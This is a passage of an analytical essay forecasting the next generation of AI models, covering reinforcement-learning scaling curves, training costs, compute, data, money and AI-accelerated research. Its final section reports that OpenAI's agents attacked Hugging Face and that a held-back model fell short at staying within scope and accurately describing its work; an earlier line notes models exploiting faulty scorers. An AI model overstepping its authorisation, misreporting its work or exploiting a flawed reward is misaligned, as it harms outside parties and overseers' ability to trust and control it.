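C is the compute spent on RL so far, and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs around that point.

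Suppose a model starts at 25%, has a ceiling of 61% and reaches its midpoint at 4,000 GPU-hours, with B equal to 1. Only the ceiling comes from the study, and the other numbers are invented.

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Pass rate | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 28.3% | |
| 4,000 | 43.0% | 14.7 points |
| 40,000 | 57.7% | 14.7 points |
| 400,000 | 60.6% | 2.9 points |
| 4,000,000 | 61.0% | 0.4 points |

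Each tenfold increase in compute improves performance by about the same amount in the middle of the curve but adds almost nothing near the ceiling, so steady gains so far do not show that the next increase will help as much.

Khatri and colleagues tested whether the early results of a training run could predict the later ones. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run and continued the run to 100,000. For a larger model, they fitted it to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and continued to 45,000. In both cases the later results closely followed the predicted curve. This method can help a developer decide whether to keep paying for a run, but the predictions extended to only two to three times the compute used for the fit. Planning the next generation would call for predictions at ten or a hundred times the compute.

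The ceiling is also the hardest part of the curve to estimate. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a curve flattens only after very long training, so a shorter run can't reliably show where it will level off.

The ceiling depends on the training recipe, which is more encouraging for the optimists. In large RL systems, one program generates the model's attempts and another updates the model, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. RL compares those probabilities, so small mismatches disturb the training. The largest single improvement reported came from reducing this mismatch by doing the last layer's arithmetic at higher precision, which raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. With the invented numbers above, the better recipe would pass 52% after about 12,000 GPU-hours, while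 the worse one couldn't exceed that level with any amount of compute.

The choice of loss function, the formula that training minimises, also changed the ceiling substantially. Most of the other popular adjustments changed only how fast the model approached it. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings, so a laboratory that chooses its method from short runs could easily pick a worse one.

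The ceiling also applies only to one model and one set of problems. A larger model reached a higher ceiling, and Khatri and colleagues added compute by repeating the same roughly 52,000 training problems, whereas a company can write new ones. The study is therefore useful for showing that a particular RL run will stop improving, but it can't show that RL in general will.

### Ten thousand times the compute

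Ord made a much more pessimistic estimate in October 2025, using two graphs that OpenAI published when it announced o1. Both showed the model's score on AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam for school students. The score rose with test-time compute in one graph and with RL compute in the other. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but each covered a roughly hundredfold range.

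Using a hundred times more test-time compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because the RL line was roughly half as steep, Ord concluded that going from 20% to 80% through RL would take two hundredfold increases, or 10,000 times the compute. A later chart for o3 supported his estimate, since across both models 10,000 times more RL compute raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

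The rule is approximate. Extending the first graph's line in proportion gives about 4,300 times the compute, and extending the second's gives about 7,400 times.

Ord then estimated how much more compute it would take to match the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with RL alone. That jump took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Earlier research suggested that matching it with test-time compute takes about 1,000 times more, which is three tenfold increases. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as test-time compute does, it would need six, or a million times more compute.

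This number is much less reliable than the 10,000. It comes from multiplying rough ratios from different models and tests, so the errors compound. If RL needed one and a half times as many tenfold increases instead of twice as many, the number would be about 32,000.

Ord has a plausible explanation for the poor returns from RL. In pretraining, the model gets a correction at every token. In RL with a pass-or-fail check, it gets at most one bit of information at the end of each attempt, which can now run to more than 100,000 tokens. Ord estimates that RL gains less than a ten-thousandth as much information as pretraining does from the same compute.

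The index scores support him more than one might expect. According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1. The gain was about 4 points on Epoch AI's index and 6.5 on Anthropic's. If every tenfold increase brought 4 to 6.5 points, gaining 14 points a year from extra RL compute alone would require multiplying that compute by roughly 140 to 3,000 every year, which no company can keep up.

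OpenAI gained 7.6 points between o3-pro and GPT-5.2 Pro with little help from pretraining. If scores rose with RL compute at the same rate, that gain would have taken 15 to 80 times more RL compute in six months. OpenAI could perhaps have managed a 15-fold increase, because RL started as a small part of its training, but an 80-fold increase is hard to believe. Much of the gain probably came from better methods, along with more varied training tasks and longer thinking.

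The main weakness in using Ord's estimate as a forecast is that his lines show the gains from more compute when the method stays much the same, but the method keeps changing. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms, and that AI may speed up the search for more of them. He didn't say how much of this was in RL. But if one fix to numerical precision can raise a ceiling by 9 percentage points, it isn't surprising that a few hundred researchers find other improvements.

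Ord's lines also describe RL on base models of nearly equal quality. The base models of o1 and o3 differ by 0.002 in log-perplexity, while GPT-6.2 Astra's is about 0.14 better than either. If a stronger base model learns more from each unit of RL, the slope of Ord's lines underestimates GPT-7's gains from RL.

Finally, a school exam is a poor measure of the later benefits of RL, because a model that already scores 88% has little left to gain there, however much better it becomes at repairing software. Ord partly dealt with this by comparing o1, o3 and GPT-5 on other tests. He found that each new model matched its predecessor with about a third of the tokens, which fits his rule if RL compute rose tenfold each time. But he inferred GPT-5's tenfold increase from this pattern, so the GPT-5 comparison can't also confirm the rule.

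### What the next increase costs

Scaling up RL can be worthwhile even with poor returns if RL uses a small enough share of training compute, as it did early on. If that share is s, using ten times as much compute for RL multiplies total training compute by 1 + 9s. The total rises by 9% if RL's share is 1%, but becomes 5.5 times as large if the share is 50%.

A developer that starts at 1% and keeps multiplying by ten soon notices the difference:

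| RL compute, relative to the start | Total training compute, relative to the start | RL's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1% |
| 10 | 1.09 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.99 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 10.99 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 100.99 | 99% |

The first hundredfold increase in RL only doubles the total cost of training, while the second multiplies it by about fifty. If both bring the same improvement, the first is an excellent deal, but the second may not be worth doing.

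The dispute is partly about where developers are in this table. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 models made reasoning widely available in January 2025, was near the top. Khatri and colleagues report that it spent 100,000 GPU-hours on RL for R1-Zero, or 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute. In July 2025 xAI showed a chart on which Grok 4 had used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hadn't quite reached that point in October 2025 but were probably close. He allowed for one more cheap tenfold increase and expected little after that.

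The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, which releases open-weight models, published newer figures in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), by its LLM-Core team. The company reports spending $2.6 million on RL for its larger model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, and $0.9 million for the smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash. During RL, Pro's score on the programming test DeepSWE rose from 58.4 to 72.6, and Flash's from 48.7 to 65.7. OpenAI reported 72.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though perhaps on a different version of the test.

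These sums are small for an industry that buys chips by the hundred thousand, but pretraining these models was fairly cheap too. The Pro model uses 42 billion of its roughly one trillion parameters for each token, and Xiaomi trained it on 30 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, that took about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour (both assumptions), pretraining cost around $10 million. RL would then be about a fifth of the combined cost.

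If that guess is right, another tenfold increase in RL would multiply Xiaomi's training bill by 2.8, adding about $23 million. A large company could afford that if the scores kept rising. A second tenfold increase would add about ten times as much and be harder to justify. The estimate leaves out mid-training, failed runs and the people who build the training tasks, so the true multiple could be noticeably lower or higher.

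In a single reinforcement learning (RL) step, Xiaomi has the model attempt 1,568 problems 16 times each, for a total of about 25,000 attempts and 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens. For the Pro model, generating the attempts accounted for 43.8% of the RL cost, updating the model for 43.5%, and grading for 12.7%.

Grading used to cost almost nothing because it only required running unit tests. Xiaomi now also pays for AI graders that compare the attempts at each problem. Two programs may both pass the tests even though one contains a dozen unnecessary changes. Unit tests alone would earn them the same reward, but the graders can give the cleaner one more. This partly addresses Karpathy's complaint that RL reinforces the detours in a successful attempt along with the good decisions, and Xiaomi says it also leads to shorter solutions.

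Better grading could extend RL to work that has no clear right answer. Xiaomi reports steady gains in programming, web development, office workflows, visual tasks and cybersecurity, a wider range than the competition mathematics where RL first succeeded. However, these results are self-reported, and two of the tests are Xiaomi's own.

### Whether RL creates abilities

A more efficient way to run RL won't help much if, as OpenAI's essay suggests, RL mainly draws out abilities the base model already has. Researchers have tried to test this suggestion by giving the base model many more attempts at each problem.

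The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. Suppose a test has only two problems, and RL changes a model's chances on them as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Model | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 5% | 7.5% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

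RL makes the model six times better on a single attempt. With a hundred attempts, the base model solves nearly everything, but the trained model still can't solve B. RL has made the model more reliable at A and removed its ability to solve B, without adding any new ability.

Shen and colleagues summarise three experiments from 2025. Yue and colleagues found that base models matched or beat their RL-trained versions when given many attempts at each problem, and argued that RL mainly sharpens patterns the base model already prefers. Yuan and colleagues argued that RL combines skills from pretraining into new ones. Sun and colleagues found support for both views, with sudden breakthroughs on some problems and complete failure on others.

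Another reply was that the early experiments stopped too soon. In a project called ProRL, researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for about 2,000 steps on a wide mixture of tasks and reported that it could solve some problems that the base model failed on every attempt. Khatri and colleagues have since run RL for about 3.5 times as long, but they studied the average pass rate, so their run doesn't settle whether even longer training adds new abilities.

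Problem difficulty explains part of the disagreement. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to train three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They sorted problems by how often one of these models solved them before RL. On the easy set, where that model succeeded 30% to 60% of the time, RL mostly made the models more reliable at solving problems. On the hard set, where it succeeded at most one time in sixteen, RL increased the number of problems the models could solve at all.

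It did so only when the models made enough attempts. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, 512 attempts give it a 40% chance of at least one success, compared with under 1% for eight attempts. More attempts also use more compute. Cheng and colleagues found that the best number of attempts per problem rises with the compute budget and then levels off. In one set of experiments they tried as many as 2,048, but 512 remained the best even at the largest budgets.

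Reinforcement learning is a limited way to give a model an ability that the base model barely has. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, the model will almost always learn nothing from 512 attempts.

The most careful study of the two stages together used chess, where researchers can control all of a model's training data. Shen and colleagues trained networks of 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves in human games. They then fine-tuned the networks on examples of exploring several lines of play before choosing a move, and applied RL with chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if it got every move of the solution right.

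RL clearly improved the chance of solving a puzzle at the first attempt. For the three largest of the four model sizes compared, the chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts stayed almost flat, and sometimes fell slightly. That looks like Yue's result. But when the researchers examined individual moves, they found that RL strengthened correct moves the model already favored on easy puzzles, while on hard ones it could bring out correct moves that had been almost absent. It also strengthened wrong moves on the hard puzzles, which helps explain why the overall number of solvable puzzles barely changed.

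A language model gives nearly every sequence of tokens at least a tiny probability, so an ability that is "almost absent" is about as close to "new" as it can get. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and the base model gets each one right 90% of the time. If the steps are independent and any error ruins the whole job, the model completes it about once in 38,000 attempts. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 99%, the model completes the job 37% of the time. Whether RL improved an existing skill or taught the model a new one depends on whether we judge it by the steps or by the whole job.

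The second description is more useful for forecasting GPT-7. Much of what customers want from agents is long work made of fairly ordinary steps, and RL can make models much better at such work without requiring them to invent anything. The first description matters more for problems that need an idea the base model almost never produces. For those problems, the evidence suggests that more RL on the same base will be slow and expensive, and may not work.

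### What a better base model adds

Shen and colleagues also measured how much RL depends on pretraining. When they gave chess models the same amount of RL compute, pretraining loss predicted quite well how good the models would be afterwards. Over the range they could test, each tenfold increase in RL compute raised a model's success rate by a fixed amount, and that amount was larger for models pretrained on more games. They saw the same pattern when they trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text.

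This is compatible with Kaplan's figures because the two comparisons varied different things. Shen and colleagues held RL constant, changed the pretraining, and found that loss mattered. Kaplan found that post-training also mattered when comparing models with nearly the same loss. A developer can improve either pretraining or post-training, and improving one makes improving the other more valuable.

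The best share of compute for RL grew with the total amount available. When compute was limited, it was better to put nearly all of it into pretraining, because RL on a weak model achieves little. For a chess model with 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as total compute increased.

Those percentages are not a guide to GPT-7, because the chess models have a vocabulary of 81 tokens, every puzzle has one right answer, and the largest network is about a thousandth the size of Xiaomi's. But the direction of the result fits developers' shift of compute towards RL in 2025. It also gives a reason to expect more from RL in the next generation than Ord's lines imply, because those lines come from a period when OpenAI's base models were not improving. If GPT-7 starts from a log-perplexity of 0.73 or lower, the same RL budget should achieve more than it did for o3.

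## Whether compute, data, money and research will suffice

A better base model with more reinforcement learning should make a better GPT-7, but the developer needs chips, text, practice tasks, money, and researchers who find better methods. To some extent it can trade one of these for another. For example, a method that gets the same result from half the computation is worth as much as a second data center, and the developer can use it without waiting for a new grid connection.

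### Compute

The most detailed public figures on a recent training run are for GPT-6 Astra. Infobae, an Argentine news site, reports that OpenAI trained it on 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation) in Abilene, Texas, over 90 to 120 days. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, expects a successor to use 400,000. He did not say when that run would start or how long it would take.

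The total number of operations is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, the time in seconds and the utilisation. Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

| | Astra | Successor | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 400,000 | Infobae's report; Huang's forecast |
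| Peak operations per second, per chip | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | assumes Nvidia GB200 chips and 16-bit arithmetic |
| Utilisation | 40% | 40% | assumed |
| Length of run | 90–120 days | 90–120 days | reported for Astra, assumed for the successor |
| Total operations | 0.8–1.0 × 10²⁷ | 3.1–4.1 × 10²⁷ | the product |

The totals could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Arithmetic with 8-bit numbers would double the peak speed, while a utilisation of 25% would cut the total by more than a third. But the estimate for Astra is close to the 10²⁷ operations which Transformer calculated GPT-5 would have needed to keep up the old trend. OpenAI seems to have reached that amount of compute about a year late.

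The next increase in compute looks small compared with the hundredfold step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, or even the tenfold step to GPT-4.5. Four times as many chips would give four times the compute. If the new chips were also twice as fast and the run lasted twice as long, the increase would be sixteenfold, but nobody has announced either.

Power is one reason the number of chips can't simply grow tenfold. Nvidia sells GB200s in racks of 72, and each rack draws about 140 kilowatts, so 400,000 chips would fill about 5,556 racks and draw 778 megawatts. Infobae's estimate multiplies this by 1.5 to cover cooling and other systems, which gives about 1.2 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. That factor seems high for a new data center, and with 1.2 the total would be 0.93 gigawatts. Either way, the training run could take up the entire Stargate complex in Abilene, and OpenAI would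 have to serve its customers from elsewhere.

The world as a whole has plenty of chips for such a run. Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100s, an older Nvidia chip. Its best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. A GB200 is worth about 2.5 H100s at the speed assumed above, so 400,000 GB200s equal about a million H100s. That was 6% of the world's capacity then, but at least a quarter of what the three companies had.

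Anthropic appears to have more room to scale up its training runs. According to ITHome, most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many far less. At 40% utilisation, about 29,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. A run of Astra's estimated size would take about ten times that many operations, and Huang's 400,000-chip run would take thirty or forty times as many. If Anthropic reached the frontier with such small runs, a much bigger Claude 6 is at least possible.

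However, "most" allows for a few large exceptions, which may include the most important models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* lists extra training compute as a likely factor in the jump to Claude Mythos Preview. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd raises the possibility that the jump came from an unusually large increase in compute that Anthropic couldn't keep repeating.

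Small runs have their own advantage, since a company can do more of them. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. A developer can learn from each model what to change in the next. A company that puts all its chips into a single four-month run has to wait longer to learn from its mistakes.

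### Data

In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated the stock of public, human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate covers only text good enough for training and already allows for using it several times. The researchers expected developers to exhaust the stock between 2026 and 2032. The Skeptic in Patel's debate, who thought in 2023 that this would happen within a year, was too early.

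Whether GPT-7 will need more text than this depends on how its developer divides compute between a larger network and more data. If C is the number of operations and r is the number of training tokens per parameter, the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives

training tokens = √(C × r / 6)

Under the Chinchilla law, the best ratio is about 20 training tokens per parameter if only pretraining compute counts. But models also generate enormous numbers of tokens during RL and for customers, and a smaller network uses less compute for each one. Developers therefore train smaller networks on much more text than the Chinchilla ratio implies. Xiaomi used 30 trillion tokens for a model with 42 billion active parameters, a ratio of about 714. Reiner Pope, who runs a chip startup, suggests in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Reiner Pope* that RL may raise the ratio to a hundred times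 the Chinchilla value, or about 2,000.

| Training tokens per parameter | Tokens needed for 10²⁷ operations | Tokens needed for 4 × 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (Chinchilla) | 58 trillion | 115 trillion |
| 714 (Xiaomi) | 345 trillion | 690 trillion |
| 2,000 (Pope) | 577 trillion | 1,155 trillion |

With the Chinchilla ratio, even the larger run needs well under half of the estimated stock of text, but with Xiaomi's ratio, a run of Astra's size already needs slightly more than all of it. Both figures are for runs that use all their compute for pretraining. If half of the compute goes to RL, a run needs about 30% less text.

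A developer that runs short of text can still use its extra chips to train a larger network. The larger model would be more expensive to run, so the first effect of a data shortage would probably be higher prices. The shortage would stop progress only if customers refused to pay them.

The alternative is to have models write the missing text. Two results from 2024 explain much of the disagreement about this. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, writing in *Nature*, trained a model on text and then trained each later model on the output of the one before. The models gradually lost the rare parts of the original text and eventually produced nonsense, which the researchers called model collapse. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues then showed that the collapse depends on discarding the original text. If each generation of synthetic text is added to the real text, the loss stays within bounds.

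Developers keep training on internet text, so the second experiment is closer to what they do. But a model can avoid collapse without improving, and it can't learn new facts about the world from its own guesses. Synthetic text is most useful when something outside the model can check it. Suppose a model solves a programming problem once in a hundred attempts, and the developer keeps only the attempts that pass the unit tests. Every program in the resulting training set passes, although the model usually fails, because the tests added information about which attempts to keep.

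RL environments apply the same idea to longer work. An environment is a practice task that comes with everything the model needs to attempt it, and an automatic way to score the result. For example, it might include a copy of a company's software with a known fault. The Information reported in 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments within a year. That is about as much as the top estimate for the cost of Astra's whole training run.

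Unlike text, training environments become less useful as a model improves, because it learns nothing from a problem that it always solves. A better model therefore needs harder problems. A person can write a short mathematics exercise in an hour, but a task that takes a skilled person three weeks is much more work to design and score. AI can help to write such tasks, as long as somebody checks that the scoring works, because a model trained with a faulty scorer learns to exploit the fault.

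The supply of text therefore seems adequate for the next generation, with some loss of efficiency. Good tasks for long or subjective work are scarcer. Xiaomi's wide range of RL gains is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many months-long projects people can turn into reliable tests.

### Money

Astra's training run was expensive, but a company of OpenAI's size could easily afford it. Infobae gives an estimate of $500 million to $1 billion, which is the number of chip-hours multiplied by an assumed price. Running 100,000 chips costs $540 million for 90 days at $2.50 per chip-hour, and about $1 billion for 120 days at $3.50. The estimate doesn't come from audited accounts, and it leaves out salaries, failed runs and earlier experiments.

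At the same prices, 400,000 chips would cost between $2.2 billion and $4 billion. The larger problem is that someone has to build the data center first. Huang said in 2025 that a gigawatt of AI capacity costs $50 billion to $60 billion, most of it for chips and other equipment. At that rate, a 1.2-gigawatt site would cost $60 billion to $72 billion. Renting out all of its chips at $2.50 to $3.50 an hour would bring in $9 billion to $12 billion a year, so the owner would need at least five years of full use to recover the investment, before paying for electricity. A training run fills the site for only a few months, so the rest of the revenue has to come from customers.

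Customer spending on AI has grown quickly so far. Todd estimates that the leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. The companies were private at the time, so these figures should be treated as unaudited. If they are roughly right, growth has sped up each year.

No company can grow this fast for long. One with $20 billion in revenue that grew 4.7-fold a year would have about $2 trillion after three years. When growth slows, borrowing becomes harder to justify. As early as November 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI says your routine work is too mundane for you to notice* connected the large debts companies were taking on for data centers with worries about a bubble.

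Anthropic's stock market listing has eased the financial pressure on one of the three companies. Before the listing, KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that it could be the largest ever. Listed companies have to publish audited accounts, so outsiders will soon have better numbers for at least one developer. Money looks sufficient for GPT-7, Claude 6 and Gemini 5. The generation after that would be much more exposed to a fall in investors' confidence, because a fourfold increase would turn $4 billion into $16 billion, and the data centers would cost hundreds of billions.

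### What a completed task costs

Ord worries more about the cost of using a trained model than about the cost of training it. If GPT-7 reaches its best scores only by thinking for hours, most customers won't pay for that level of performance. He has pointed out that METR's well-known chart, which shows models completing longer and longer tasks, leaves out the cost of running the models on those tasks, and he suspects that this cost has been rising too.

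By contrast, Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of reaching a given score had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50-fold. OpenAI has claimed a similar rate, a 40-fold yearly fall in the price of a unit of intelligence, according to The Decoder.

The two sides are mostly measuring different things. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Model | Cost of one attempt | Success rate | Cost per completed task |
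|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's best model | $2.00 | 10% | $20 |
| This year's best model | $8.00 | 80% | $10 |
| This year's small model | $0.10 | 10% | $1 |

Epoch AI's method compares the first row with the last, because the small model now matches last year's best. By this measure, the price has fallen 20-fold. Ord is interested in the best available model, which now costs four times as much per attempt as last year's. Its cost per completed task is half as much, since it needs fewer attempts, but this assumes that checking for failures is free. If a person spends $5 worth of time checking each attempt, the small model costs $51 per completed task and this year's best costs about $16.

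A fair comparison would also have to use the same task each year, but people give new models harder work. A customer's bill can therefore rise every year while the price of doing the same job falls.

GPT-6 Astra cost customers more than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is unclear whether they got better performance. The two models scored about the same on Artificial Analysis's launch-day index, but Astra scored higher on the revised index. Epoch AI is probably right that today's best performance will soon be cheap, and Ord is probably right that the first people to get GPT-7's best performance will pay a lot for it.

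A large part of the cost of RL training comes from running the model to generate attempts, so anything that makes a model cheaper to run also makes RL cheaper.

### Better methods

Researchers usually measure progress in methods by the compute needed to reach a given log-perplexity. A 2024 Epoch AI study of models from 2012 to 2023 found that this amount halved about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months. That is about a 2.8-fold gain each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

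Some newer comparisons give similar numbers, and others give much larger ones. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), by Magic, a startup that builds coding models, includes both. Magic calculated that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, released about a year earlier, and that Meta's Muse Spark was 3.3 times as efficient as Kimi K2.

Magic makes much bolder claims for its own method. It says it matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, for about $500,000. It then trained a model with ten times as much compute, for about $4 million, and reports a lower loss on text prediction tests than any open base model. It estimates that reaching the same loss with DeepSeek's method would cost more than $100 million.

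Magic made these measurements itself, and it gave less weight to subjects such as local news and sport because it wants to build models for programming and AI research. Even within the subjects it favoured, its advantage over DeepSeek V4 Pro ranges from 21-fold on mathematics papers to 127-fold on worked solutions to mathematics problems. On those same solutions, its advantage over Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra is only 15-fold. Magic also hadn't shown that its finished models were any better at real work. It did guard against obvious errors, for example by measuring loss in bits per byte and removing test documents that resembled its training data. If even a tenth of the claimed gain is real, compute is less of a limit than one would expect from the number of chips.

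As a rough forecast for pretraining, a run with four times the compute and the 2.8-fold efficiency gain of a normal year would be worth about 11 times the compute with today's methods, or 7 to 21 times with the range above. Getting from GPT-6.2 Astra's log-perplexity of 0.76 to the middle of Pachocki's window takes about 8 times the compute if the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code is 0.5, and 46 times if it is 0.6. These gains would probably be enough in the first case but clearly not in the second. OpenAI's internal model had already reached 0.73 by November, which is part of the way there.

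### How much AI speeds up the research

It may no longer be right to assume an ordinary year of progress. After 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled in pace. The 95% interval for the speed-up on Anthropic's in-house index was 1.5 to 2.8 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

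If the pace went from 1 to 2, AI would therefore have contributed 0.8 of the increase. Without AI, Anthropic would have progressed at 1.2 times the old rate, so AI makes its progress about 1.7 times as fast. Some earlier estimates were much lower. *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up at 1.6 for engineering work, but only 1.15 to 1.2 for AI progress as a whole.

The gap between those two numbers comes from the parts of research that AI doesn't accelerate. If AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor of s, the whole job speeds up by

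1 / ( (1 − f) + f/s )

Suppose engineering is 40% of the work and the rest, such as waiting for experiments to finish, takes as long as before. If engineering became 1.6 times as fast, the whole job would be 1.18 times as fast. If engineering became 12 times as fast, the whole job would be only 1.58 times as fast, and even if engineering took no time, the whole job would be only 1.67 times as fast.

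That helps explain why Anthropic's staff can feel so much more productive than the company's results imply. In informal polls, they estimated that the latest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up employees doesn't speed up the company as much.

Researchers' productivity can also be estimated from the amount of code they produce. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that each researcher became more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues disagree, and it is doubtful that the new code is as good and as concise. In one simple model, research output grows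 with the cube root of the amount of code, so eight times as much code doubles output. If the AI needs two lines where a person needed one, the increase is equivalent to only four times as much code, and output rises by about 60%.

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026 and took part in over 90%, according to the company's own measurements, reported in Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). But people at Anthropic told METR that most of the speed-up came from AI helping human researchers. Anthropic also interviewed the people who made the advances in Mythos Preview, and says the gains it could identify came from human research. This is compatible with METR's view that other causes played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

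Anthropic had earlier reported no sustained doubling of its pace. METR's finding is newer and includes unreleased models, and METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration. The newer figure deserves more weight, but outsiders can check very little of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defends the redactions, saying the details could help others go faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research.

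The doubling may also be an overestimate. The index relies on tasks that are easy to check, which RL improves most. METR acknowledges that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the acceleration is a return to normal.

### An avalanche of ideas

Pachocki thinks an avalanche of pretraining advances is possible as soon as 2027, which would be much more than a doubling. According to Free Press Journal, he reasons that simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years, so there may be many more for AI to find. He expects something like the run of answers that OpenAI's models have produced in mathematics.

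The comparison with mathematics has a weakness. A mathematician or a proof-checking program can confirm a proof without building anything, but someone has to train a model to confirm that a new architecture works, and a small model may not be enough. Magic found that many changes that improve tiny models don't improve big ones. If a convincing test costs $4 million, as Magic's larger run did, then testing a thousand promising ideas costs $4 billion, which equals the top estimate for the cost of a 400,000-chip training run.

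AI could reduce this cost by choosing better experiments, noticing failures sooner and predicting large results from small ones. Pachocki could therefore be right about the avalanche even if most of the ideas are worthless. But a doubling at one company, with wide error bars, is far short of an avalanche. thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The extrapolation usefully shows what the current trend implies, but the last parts of a job are often the hardest to automate.

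### The input that runs short first

Computing capacity is the resource most likely to run short first, more because of the other work that needs chips than because of the final training run. The same chips have to train the new model, generate its RL attempts, test researchers' ideas and serve the customers who pay for them. AI agents that do research also need chips, and Anthropic already had more than 30,000 research and engineering agents working at the same time. If AI produces ideas faster than the company can test them, extra chips become more valuable and extra ideas less so.

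METR looked for bottlenecks in methods, training compute, experiment compute and data, and saw no evidence of one that would stop progress at Anthropic within 12 months. It isn't confident in that assessment, which changed several times as it received more information. If METR is right, GPT-7 and its rivals will probably arrive before any shortage. The shortage would instead affect the generation after them, which would need several more gigawatts of capacity, and those take years to build.

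## Whether developers will hold the next generation back

A developer with enough chips, data and money may still choose to put off training a model, keep a trained model for its own staff, or release it with the most dangerous abilities blocked. Customers would see a late or disappointing GPT-7, and some would wrongly conclude that the training method had stopped working. People made roughly this mistake in late 2024 about Claude 3.5 Opus, which Anthropic had reportedly trained successfully but kept in-house.

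The two explanations lead to very different forecasts. A company can end a safety delay whenever it decides its safeguards are good enough, but if reinforcement learning has stopped improving the models, someone has to invent a better method.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's first pause came after its own agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI announced on 18 August a two-week pause in the RL that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August. GPT-6 Astra still came out on 3 September.

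Later that month OpenAI stopped training its most capable systems. It had only recently resumed training them by 17 November, after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In late September it also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI said the model wasn't as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. Neither complaint suggests that the model was too weak.

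OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, nearly two months after scrapping the earlier version. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. At the recent rate of 14 ECI points a year, two months of progress amounts to about 2.3 points, which is hard to distinguish from noise in a single model's score.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that Anthropic also cut back its RL, pausing its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The pause doesn't seem to have delayed the company for long, because it had new internal models in September and November.

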